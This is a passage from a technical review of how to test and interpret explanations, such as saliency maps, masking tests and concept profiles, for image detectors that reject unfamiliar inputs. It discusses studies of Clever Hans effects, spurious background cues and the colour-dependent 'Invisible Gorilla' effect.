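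Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, because both methods multiply by the input and the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise. But the signs of the values changed, which a user who looks only at brightness would miss, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once.

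How a map of a rejection score should respond to randomisation depends on the detector. The Mahalanobis score does not use the final layer, so randomising that layer does not change the score, and a faithful map should not change either. A Grad-CAM map of a class score would change, so randomising the final layer would quickly confirm that the brain-tumour system's maps do not explain its distance test. A user who randomises earlier layers has to recompute the class means and covariance, because the old ones describe features the network no longer produces.

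Later work has weakened the case for ranking methods by this test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods under randomisation but clearly better when they blurred the marked regions and measured the effect on the output. They give two reasons:

- The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two pictures look, is close to zero for unrelated noise. A noisy method therefore appears to respond strongly to randomisation.
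- Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for a while. If those layers ignore a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after.

The choice of similarity measure can even reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own maps. After full randomisation, these maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and compares pixel rankings and local edge directions instead.

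The choice of test images also matters, because even a random network's map may highlight a single centred object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the object from one group of classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation passed the test because it marked the espresso with the trained network and both halves with a random one. Similarly, a photograph of a dog beside a fox would test an open-set detector more informatively than a photograph of the fox alone.

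*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test in two ways. One version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes after full randomisation, so it doesn't need a similarity measure. The second version ranked the methods very differently from the original test, and no method was best throughout. A map of random numbers did not always come last, but every real method's maps changed to some degree. The test is therefore useful for ruling out a method whose maps stay the same when the score changes, but passing it is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

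### Comparing accepted and rejected images

The user can then check whether the maps of rejected images differ from those of accepted ones. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied a related question by keeping the images fixed and changing the network. They made maps for small pictures of clothing with one network trained on clothing and others trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The table compares the clothing network's maps with those from two of the other networks, for which the clothing pictures were OOD inputs.

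| Method | SSIM, digit network | Rank correlation, digit network | SSIM, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

With gradients and integrated gradients, the maps looked fairly similar although their pixel rankings were unrelated. Someone looking at the map of a shirt would struggle to tell whether the network had ever trained on clothing. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) summarises research from 2020 as showing that attributions cannot be used to detect OOD images, because they resemble those of an in-domain model. The figures above support that claim when maps are compared by eye, but not when their pixel rankings are compared. The maps were computed for class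 outputs, so the experiment does not show how maps of a rejection score would behave.

Software often rescales each map so that its brightest point has the value 1, which can hide real differences between images. If each of a dog's regions contributed twice as much as the fox's, the dog would score 8 and be accepted at a threshold of 6. Its rescaled map would still be identical to the fox's. Comparing maps therefore requires a common scale. The sliding-window maps in *Not All Layers Are Equal* have one because they show how far each crop's score is from the detector's threshold.

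Similar maps can still be faithful, since the same regions may support both scores. But if accepted and rejected images produce the same range of maps, a user cannot learn from a map why the detector rejected a particular image.

### Altering the marked region

Deletion tests whether the marked pixels affect the output. The tester removes pixels in the map's order of importance and reruns the network after each step. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. *Decom--CAM* (2023) summarises each test by the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. Researchers usually plot a class probability, but for a rejection they have to plot the detector's score. The tester should also remove random regions of the same size for comparison, because removing almost anything may change the score.

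For the fox, we can calculate the effect of removing each region from its contributions to the logits.

| Region removed | Dog logit | Cat logit | Max logit | Fall in max logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Ears | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Snout | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Tail | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Background | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The snout matters most, as the map indicated. Removing it lowers the score by 1.5, while removing one of the other regions lowers it by 0.67 on average. The 1.5 drop is smaller than the snout's contribution of 2.0 because cat becomes the nearest class. A test that tracked only the dog logit would not detect the change in nearest class.

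The map passes the deletion test, but the test does not show why the detector rejected the fox. No region has a negative contribution, so no deletion can raise the score, let alone bring it to the threshold of 6. Insertion has the same limitation. Adding the snout, ears, tail and background in turn gives scores of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, which rise steeply at first but stay below the threshold. Both tests show which regions raised the score. The detector rejected the fox because it lacked features that accepted dogs have, and deleting parts of the image cannot show which features are missing.

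In a real network, a region such as the catlike ears may lower the score. If covering that region raises the score, that is good evidence that it contributed to the rejection.

### The masking problem

The fox calculation assumes that removing a region removes only its contribution. In practice, a tester has to put something in its place, and a grey square makes the photograph less like the training images. This is a particularly serious problem when testing a rejection, because the detector's score is meant to measure likeness to the training images, so the grey square itself lowers the score.

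Suppose a grey square lowers the score by 1 point wherever it is placed. Covering the snout then gives 1.5 instead of 2.5, and covering the tail gives 2.5 instead of 3.5. The difference between the regions stays the same, which is why the comparison with random regions is important. But the drop may depend on the location, and a square across a face could well look stranger than one on grass.

Masking can also change the decision on an accepted image. The average accepted dog scored 8, and the background contributed only 0.5 of that. If the square itself lowers the score by 2 points, covering the background reduces the score to 5.5 and causes a rejection. Dietterich and Guyer's blurring experiment has the same ambiguity.

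With a strangeness score, covering a strange region has two opposing effects, because it removes the region's strangeness but the cover adds its own. Suppose the fox's tail adds 1.1 to the score and a grey square adds 1.5. Covering the tail with the square raises the score by 0.4, so a user might conclude that the tail had looked familiar. Covering the snout, which had lowered the score by 0.9, raises it by 2.4. The user can tell that the tail was the strange part only by comparing the two increases.

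Masking causes problems in ordinary classification too. In examples from *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024), explanations of masked images focused on the masked pixels. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) found that the shift away from natural images often makes poor maps appear better than good ones. The shape of a mask can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a network on the masks alone and found that they held almost as much information about the class as the masked images did.

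*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compares average-colour, random and blurred fills. Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that use it to replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue. All four methods have drawbacks when the target is a rejection score.

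| Fill | Main advantage | Problem when testing a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or average colour | Simple and repeatable | Adds an unnatural patch, and changes little if the region was already that colour |
| Random values | Destroys the original content | Moves the image far from the training data |
| Blur | Keeps the local colours and looks less artificial | Leaves the outline, and the blurred patch may still look unfamiliar |
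| Inpainting | Can look like a real photograph | Replaces a feature instead of removing it |

Inpainting could redraw the fox's brush-like tail, so that the test removes nothing. It could also draw a dog's tail, which adds familiar evidence and tests a different change. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, also point out that a plausible-looking picture can still be unlike the training data.

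Their own remedy keeps the simple masks but gives less weight to the stranger images. For each altered image $P_j$, they multiply the probability of class $C$ by an inlier score $s_j$, an estimate of how likely the image is to belong to the training distribution:

$$\text{adjusted score}_j = p(C \mid P_j)\, s_j.$$

This correction makes sense when the map explains a class label. It helps much less with a rejection, because $s_j$ is the same kind of quantity as the score the map is supposed to explain. The unaltered fox should already have a low inlier score, so the correction would discount every version of the image.

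*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed removing the pixels from the training images as well and retraining the network, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy then falls, the pixels held information that the network could not recover from the rest of the image. But the retrained network is not the one that rejected the fox, and its training set still contains no foxes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that this method has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

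*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) suggests using transformers, which treat an image as a collection of patches and can run with some of them left out. This avoids the need to choose a fill. But an incomplete image, like a crop in a sliding-window map, may still score low simply because it contains less evidence.

The best available control is probably to cover background areas in accepted images, using the same mask shapes and fill, and record how far the score falls. This measures the effect of the mask itself. A region of the fox matters if covering it has a clearly different effect from covering the background, preferably with more than one fill.

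### Reconstruction error and the pixels behind it

Some detectors reject an image because an autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. The usual map shows the reconstruction error at each pixel, on the assumption that the largest errors mark what is novel. Feeney and Hughes (2021) tested this assumption in *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* by comparing the error map with a gradient map of the average error.

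If $\hat x_i$ is the redrawn value of pixel $i$ and there are $n$ pixels, the average error is $\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\hat x_i)^2$, where higher means less familiar. Its gradient shows why the two maps can differ:

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial x_k} = \frac{2}{n}\left[(x_k-\hat x_k) - \sum_i (x_i-\hat x_i)\frac{\partial \hat x_i}{\partial x_k}\right].$$

The first term inside the brackets is the pixel's own error. The sum is the pixel's effect on how the autoencoder redraws the whole image. A pixel can be redrawn perfectly and still cause large errors elsewhere.

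Feeney and Hughes trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 as the novel images. For each image, they took the ten strongest pixels from the gradient map and the ten strongest from the error map, and counted how many appeared in both. The most common count was four for familiar digits and two for novel ones. At least six matched in 19% of familiar images and 8% of novel ones. They also measured the distance from each of the ten gradient-map pixels to the nearest of the ten in the error map. The images were 28 pixels wide, and in novel ones the largest of these distances averaged 8.9 pixels, so the maps were not just highlighting neighbouring pixels.

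So the error map misses many pixels that strongly affect the error. This matters for any system that presents redrawing errors as the cause of a rejection. The experiment used only one set of simple images, and it does not show that the gradient map is better at locating novelty, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and no one had marked which strokes made a 7 novel to an autoencoder trained on the digits 0 to 4.

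### Stability under small changes

The user should also recompute the map after cropping the image slightly, shifting it a little or adding a little noise. If the score and the top class stay the same but the bright region moves across the image, the map is too unreliable to show to anyone.

A map can be unstable and still faithful. A slight change to the image could switch the fox's top class, as with the blurred cat or dog, and move the brightest region from the snout to the ears, even if the score hardly changed. Averaging the maps would hide this switch.

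Stability is also weak evidence that a map depends on the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) measured the largest change in a map under small changes to the input. This measure stayed almost the same as the researchers randomised the weights. Infidelity, which measures how poorly a map predicts changes in the output, rose significantly after they randomised two or three layers. An edge detector would probably pass a stability test easily, so it makes sense to run the other tests first.

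### Do maps help people judge a rejection?

No one appears to have published an experiment on whether saliency maps help people judge open-set rejections. The closest evidence is a 2020 study in which Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. For a normal classifier, the median ratings were 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) and 3 with integrated gradients.

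In one condition, the dogs' breeds were absent from the training data, which made them unknown classes. Participants did not recommend the classifier, but mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. An open-set system may show no label when it rejects an image, so its users would not have the evidence these participants relied on. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people might behave differently in a task where they lack the expertise to spot a wrong label.

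Other studies give little reason to expect a map to make up for the missing label. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tested faithful maps, maps from a model with spurious correlations, and random maps, and concluded that pixel-level explanations had limited effectiveness. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that the rate at which participants spotted wrong decisions with the help of explanations was high in one study, about 50% in another and lower in a third.

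*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) uses a workflow closer to rejection. The system classifies the images it is most confident about on its own and passes the rest to people, who see its top label, its confidence and an explanation. But they judge whether the label is correct, not whether the image belongs to an unknown class.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Reviewers could look at a mix of correctly rejected foxes and wrongly rejected dogs and decide which rejections to overturn. One group would see the real map, another a map from a randomised network, and a third no map. If the first two groups did equally well, the content of the real map would not be helping reviewers.

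## Rejections that depend on meaningless or irrelevant regions

Suppose the map for the rejected fox marks a strip of grass at the bottom of the photograph. The map may be wrong about what the detector responded to, which the faithfulness tests can reveal. But if the detector did respond to the grass, the map is accurate and the detector is at fault. Switching to another saliency method because its map marks the fox would then only hide the problem.

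### Confident decisions from a few pixels

Ordinary image classifiers can be confident on the basis of regions that mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, call this overinterpretation. They looked for it with sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident classification on their own. If $f_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, a set of pixels $S$ is sufficient when

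$$f_c(x_S) \ge q,$$

where $x_S$ is the image after masking every pixel outside $S$ with an average value, and $q$ is a chosen confidence such as 0.99.

The search starts from the full image and masks each remaining pixel in turn, permanently removing the one whose absence leaves the confidence highest, until none are left. It then adds pixels back in reverse order until this small subset reaches the required confidence. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this takes about half a million runs of the network. For the much larger ImageNet photographs, Carter and colleagues used the gradient to rank all the remaining pixels at once and removed many per step. Those subsets are still sufficient, but they may be larger than necessary.

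On CIFAR-10, the average subset of pixels for 99% confidence contained less than 5% of the image. On ImageNet, a standard network needed about 9% of the image for 90% confidence, and those pixels were often near the border. In an image of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and in an image of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images that showed only 5% of their pixels. They averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the whole image. A ResNet-18 network classified 94.8% of the reduced test images correctly and 95.2% of the full ones.

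These patterns may be real regularities of the dataset. New networks trained only on the 5% subsets reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced the same way, compared with 51.3% when the pixels kept were chosen at random. But the original network's prediction determined which pixels were kept, so the positions of those pixels may reveal the label, as they did in the earlier study that trained a network on masks alone.

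A detector that uses the maximum softmax probability with a threshold of 0.9 accepts any image that gets 99% confidence, including one that is 95% blank and that people cannot recognise. A detector that uses max logit or energy may still reject that image, because the softmax probabilities don't determine the level of the logits.

Detectors may reject images because such patterns are missing, but this is a further inference, as Carter and colleagues tested no detectors or unknown classes. A photograph of a dog may also contain several sufficient subsets, so losing one might not lower its score much. But if the inference is right, some of the familiar features that the fox lacks could be scattered border pixels, and naming them would not help a user.

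Two changes made the subsets larger, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign of less overinterpretation. The first was averaging several networks. A subset that is enough for one network is rarely enough for another, so the average needs several patterns at once. The second was blanking out a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. For ResNet-18, this lowered accuracy on normal images by one percentage point and raised it on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

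### When the background gets an image accepted

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested how a classifier's reliance on a cue that people can recognise affects its detection of unknown images. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often the background matched the bird. At a match rate of 0.5, the background carried no information about the label. The unknown images were either scenes of water and land, which had familiar backgrounds, or unrelated images such as house numbers and indoor scenes. The detector used the energy score.

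| Match rate in training | FPR95, familiar backgrounds | AUROC, familiar backgrounds | FPR95, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 0.885 | 19.2% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 0.810 | 37.4% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 0.798 | 51.3% |

The detector accepted more unknown images as the correlation between background and label grew stronger. The classifier labelled 93.9% of the unknown water scenes "waterbird", which supports the explanation that it was responding to the water. But the results for familiar backgrounds varied by 12 to 13 percentage points between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The detector also accepted 60% of these scenes when the background was uninformative, so the correlation can't be the only cause.

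A score that rejected most unrelated images could still accept many images with familiar backgrounds. At a match rate of 0.7, the Mahalanobis score accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated images but 69.4% of the images with familiar backgrounds.

All of these errors are wrong acceptances. The same detector would probably also reject some known birds because of an unusual background, but Ming and colleagues did not test this.

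### Clever Hans effects in anomaly detectors

A correct rejection can also rest on the wrong evidence. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended gestures. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for it in three kinds of detector:

- A kernel density estimator compares an image's pixels with those of every training image.
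- An autoencoder redraws the image, and the score is the redrawing error.
- A deep one-class model measures how far the image's features lie from a central point.

In all three, a higher score means less familiar. The tests used MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of alteration, and MVTec, which has photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials. Both come with the exact location of each anomaly. The researchers traced each score back to the pixels by relevance propagation, extending the one-class method described earlier, and compared the result with the annotated anomaly. They defined

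$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{AUROC} - \text{cosine similarity of relevance and annotation}.$$

The similarity is 1 when the two patterns match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. A high Clever Hans score therefore means that the detector finds the anomalous images but its relevance falls mostly outside the anomaly. The table shows one of the worst cases for each detector, with the similarity calculated from the other two figures.

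| Detector and product | AUROC | Similarity to annotation | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator, wood | 0.947 | 0.321 | 0.626 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 0.950 | 0.259 | 0.691 |
| Deep one-class model, zipper | 0.924 | 0.175 | 0.749 |

On the wood, the density estimator responded mainly to the grain, although the defects were small holes. Kauffmann and colleagues trace this to the number of pixels. In such a large space, an image is about equally far from every training image, and the score comes close to the squared distance from their average $\bar x$:

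$$o(x) \approx \lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The grain of any plank differs from the average plank over the whole surface, which outweighs a few holes.

The autoencoder's map marked fine detail around the outside of a bottle but left out a large patch of contamination in the middle, which the autoencoder could reconstruct more easily. For the zipper, the deep model relied more on the edge between the fabric and the white background than on the place where the zipper had come open. Its features came from a network trained for classification, and Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such features fail to capture some of the ways an image can be abnormal. They attribute all three failures to the structure of the models, so more training images would not necessarily help.

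The Clever Hans score can exaggerate how much a detector relies on irrelevant regions. If an annotation covers 100 pixels and the relevance falls evenly on 25 of them, the cosine similarity between the two is 0.5. A perfect detector would then have a Clever Hans score of 0.5 even though all the relevance lies inside the defect.

A separate problem with the autoencoder is that the relevance calculation treats the redrawn image as fixed, so each pixel's share is just its own redrawing error. Feeney and Hughes found that such a map misses many of the pixels that strongly affect the error. The contamination may have disturbed the redrawing of the bottle's edge. If so, the detector did respond to the contamination, but the map failed to show it.

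Because the three detectors had different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues also averaged their scores, after scaling each to the same mean and variance on the training images. On MVTec, the combined detector had a lower average AUROC than the deep model but also a lower Clever Hans score. Its relevance overlapped more often with the real defects but still differed greatly from the annotations. They expected the combination to generalize better to new data but did not test it.

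### Cleaner images, more missed defects

Later work did test what happens when conditions change. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, examined a simple detector called D2Neighbors. It scores an image by its pixel distance to the nearest training images, and again a higher score means less familiar. On five MVTec products it had an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are really defective with the share of defects found, and 1 is perfect.)

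The pixel maps looked fairly good, with most of the relevance on the defects and some on the background. To see what the background contributed, the researchers converted each image into patterns of coarse and fine detail and back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets relevance propagation split the score among levels of detail as well as locations. The background relevance came mostly from very fine detail, which has nothing to do with the defects.

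The researchers then changed only the method for shrinking the photographs, replacing a crude method with one that smooths the result. The images were better, but F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The fine detail that smoothing removed had been adding to every image's score, so without it many defective items fell below the threshold.

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares patches using a trained network's features, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the input before scoring largely solved the problem. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the institute behind the study, warns that reducing noise can make a detector treat every image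 as normal.

An ordinary saliency map would probably not have revealed this. It shows where the evidence is, but a bright patch over a scratch could be caused by the scratch itself or by the graininess of the photograph there.

The study also found that CLIP, the network that Voyager and some other detectors use for their features, treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every test image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal feature maps that responded most to text restored it to 85.0%. A detector built on CLIP might accept an unknown object because its photograph has a familiar caption, but the study did not test open-set detection.

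### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

A detector can also respond to the right object because of something irrelevant, such as its colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied the detection of unfamiliar objects in images, such as ink marks on skin. They found that when such objects are hard to detect, detectors usually do better if the object resembles the region the classifier uses. With a skin-lesion classifier, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink.

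The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. The result is surprising because researchers usually expect inputs that look more like the training data to be harder to detect.

Most of the test images show covariate shift, since the lesion still belongs to a known class. Rejecting them is still reasonable because the classifier's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink.

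#### The experiments

The study compared 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, using 3,795 settings and three kinds of network. The researchers labelled the colours of unfamiliar objects in 11,355 images from public datasets. They then compared each object's average colour with that of the region the classifier was meant to use. For skin lesions, green, purple and black ink counted as dissimilar. Red ink counted as similar, as did the red, orange and yellow colour charts that photographers place beside a lesion.

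For methods that use the network's internal features, AUROC was an average of 7.1 percentage points lower on dissimilar ink and charts than on similar ones. For methods that use its outputs or its last layer of features, AUROC was only 1.5 points lower, but these methods were not better detectors overall. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.575 for similar charts and 0.554 for dissimilar ones, while the Mahalanobis score had 0.967 and 0.954. Only one method, which redraws images with a diffusion model, showed no loss on any of the skin benchmarks.

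Red and black charts might also differ in size or position, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured them while keeping their texture. Turning the similar charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving the dissimilar charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. These changes support the role of colour, but they are small, and the study had no such control for ink, where the gap was much larger.

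The most convincing experiment changed the brightness of the region the classifier relied on. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, by an average AUROC difference of 6.31%. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the score detected dark squares better, by 4.28%. The squares were the same in both cases, so their brightness alone cannot explain the reversal.

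The evidence for ink is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Only 22 images contained red ink and no other colour. A test comparing red with green ink was highly significant, but it compared 25 trained networks on the same images. It shows that the gap doesn't depend on a particular training run, but gives little evidence of how the gap would change with other photographs. The researchers also chose the best settings separately for each type of object, and show that measuring the Mahalanobis score at a different layer can remove the advantage of red ink.

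The colour categories are also sometimes doubtful. For metal nuts in MVTec, blue and black ink are almost equally far from the nut's colour, and the paper is inconsistent about which of them counts as similar.

#### Why colour changes the score

Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes the features mainly in directions where the training images vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score gives these directions less weight. Suppose black ink shifts the features by 6 in a direction with a variance of 9, and red ink shifts them by 3 in a direction with a variance of 1. The black ink adds $36/9 = 4$ to the squared distance and the red ink adds $9/1 = 9$, even though the black ink shifts the features more.

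To check this, they split the features into independent directions and measured how well each one separated similar from dissimilar objects. Directions with more variance in the training images tended to separate the colours better, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.47, so this is probably only part of the explanation. Discounting high-variance directions is useful in other settings, such as Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments, where the low-variance directions were better for rejection.

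#### Two attempted fixes

The first fix randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Strong variation raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.873 for similar ink and 0.752 for dissimilar ink, but most of the gap remained. For some other methods, the gap grew or reversed. The classifier's accuracy also fell by 5.5 percentage points.

The other fix was to remove the five feature directions that best separated the two groups of colours. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the detector uses

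$$f_\perp = (I-UU^\top)f$$

in place of the original features $f$. The researchers found the directions using the colour charts and then tested the detectors on ink.

| Detector | Similar ink, before and after | Dissimilar ink, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 0.770, 0.775 | 0.636, 0.758 |
| Feature norm (length of the feature vector) | 0.751, 0.753 | 0.529, 0.745 |
| XOOD-M (extreme feature values) | 0.808, 0.685 | 0.639, 0.610 |

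The gap almost disappeared for the Mahalanobis score and the feature norm, with no loss on similar ink. XOOD-M got worse on both similar and dissimilar ink. Removing more directions was also harmful, and with ten removed, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell to 0.537 for similar ink and 0.594 for dissimilar ink. The method needs labelled examples of unfamiliar objects in different colours, so it suits a known weakness better than a completely new kind of object.

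#### What a map would miss

Anthony and colleagues used seven saliency methods to check that the classifier focused on the lesion, and in their examples it did. But those maps explain the classifier's diagnosis, not how the detector scored the ink.

Even an accurate map of the Mahalanobis score could mislead users. If it marked a red ink stroke on a rejected image, a user would naturally conclude that the ink caused the rejection, even though the detector might accept the same stroke in black. The user would have to change the colour and run the detector again to find out.

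### Telling a meaningless cue from an unfamiliar one

A marked region can be meaningful even if people don't recognise it. The fox's fur, for example, might have a fine texture that distinguishes foxes from dogs but that people overlook. A cue can also be easy to recognise but irrelevant. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which were in the photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer.

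More test images from the same source will not settle the matter, because they usually contain the same cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that performance can drop sharply when a misleading cue changes or disappears. So the tester should separate the cue from the object:

1. Confirm that the map is faithful to the detector's score.
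2. Keep the object and change the cue, for example by finding photographs of foxes without grass.
3. Keep the cue and change the object, for example by finding dogs on similar grass.
4. Repeat the comparison with images from another camera or place.

If the score changes with the grass, the detector is using something irrelevant to the animal's identity. If it changes with the fox in every setting, the marked region probably contains a real feature, which an expert on foxes may be able to identify. Real photographs are better than edited ones because an edit can itself cause a rejection.

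Which regions are irrelevant also depends on the task. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) trains classifiers to rely less on the background, which improves accuracy on several unusual test sets, but notes that some classes depend more on context than others. Fine detail that is noise in a photograph of a bottle might be the defect in a photograph of cloth.

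A detector can often reject the right images for a bad reason. Suppose a test set contains 100 images of foxes, which the detector should reject, and 100 of dogs, which it should accept. Snow appears in 90 of the fox images and 10 of the dog images, and the other images show grass. A detector that rejects every image with snow and ignores the animals would reject 90 foxes and 10 dogs, for an AUROC of 0.90. If every photograph showed snow, it would reject all the dogs too, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Faithful maps would mark the snow around both the rejected foxes and the rejected dogs, so it helps to examine the maps of mistaken rejections alongside those of correct ones.

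## Explaining a detector through learned concepts

A saliency map that marks the snow around a fox doesn't show which property of the snow mattered. It also can't mark a feature that a dog has and the fox lacks. A concept-based explanation lists properties instead of places. A concept is a direction or unit in the network's internal features that a person can name, such as "furry skin". Each image has a value for the concept that shows how strongly it is present.

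To explain a rejection, the user compares the image's concept values with the average values for accepted images of the predicted class. Here is an invented profile for the fox, which the classifier would have labelled "dog".

| | Furry skin | Dog's muzzle | Dog's tail | Catlike ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted dog | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Fox | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.5 |

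The profile shows that the dog's tail is missing and that the catlike ears are unexpected. It is much like the contribution deficits described earlier, but its entries have names. If the network has no feature for brush-like tails, the profile will show a missing dog's tail and nothing in its place. The differences also don't measure how much each feature contributed to the score. The ears could have affected the score more than the tail did, depending on how the detector uses the features.

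### Rebuilding the detector from concepts

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, ICML 2023) describes a way to learn concepts for a particular detector and check that they account for its behaviour. The method splits a trained classifier at a late convolutional layer. The part before the split turns an image into features $\phi(x)$, with one row for each patch of the image, and the part after it turns those features into class probabilities.

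A concept is a vector $c_i$ of length 1 in the feature space. If the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, the concept scores are

$$v(x) = \phi(x)\,C,$$

which gives one number per concept for each patch. There are far fewer concepts than features, so this step discards information. A small neural network $g$ then tries to rebuild the original features from the concept scores alone:

$$\hat\phi(x) = g(v(x)).$$

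The detector and the rest of the classifier run on the rebuilt features. If they behave as they did on the original features, the concepts have kept the information that the detector needs.

Choi and colleagues measure this by detection completeness:

$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \text{AUROC}(\text{rebuilt features}) - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}(\text{original features}) - 0.5}.$$

Subtracting 0.5 removes the AUROC that guessing would achieve. A completeness of 1 means the detector separates known from unknown images as well as it did before, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. For example, if a detector's original AUROC was 0.90, a completeness of 0.671 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.77 on the rebuilt features.

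Even when completeness is high, the rebuilt detector could accept some images that the original rejected, and reject some that the original accepted, without any change in the AUROC. Completeness also covers all of $g$'s input, which is the scores of up to 100 concepts at every patch, while the user sees a bar chart of only five concepts with one value each. A completeness of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that those five bars account for 96% of the detector's performance.

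### Making accepted and rejected images look different

Concepts can preserve the detector's behaviour and still be useless to a reader if accepted and rejected images have similar bar charts. Choi and colleagues therefore also measure concept separability. For each concept, they take the largest absolute score over the patches of an image. Among images with the same predicted class, they then compare the average $\mu_{\text{in}}$ for those that the detector accepts with the average $\mu_{\text{out}}$ for those that it rejects:

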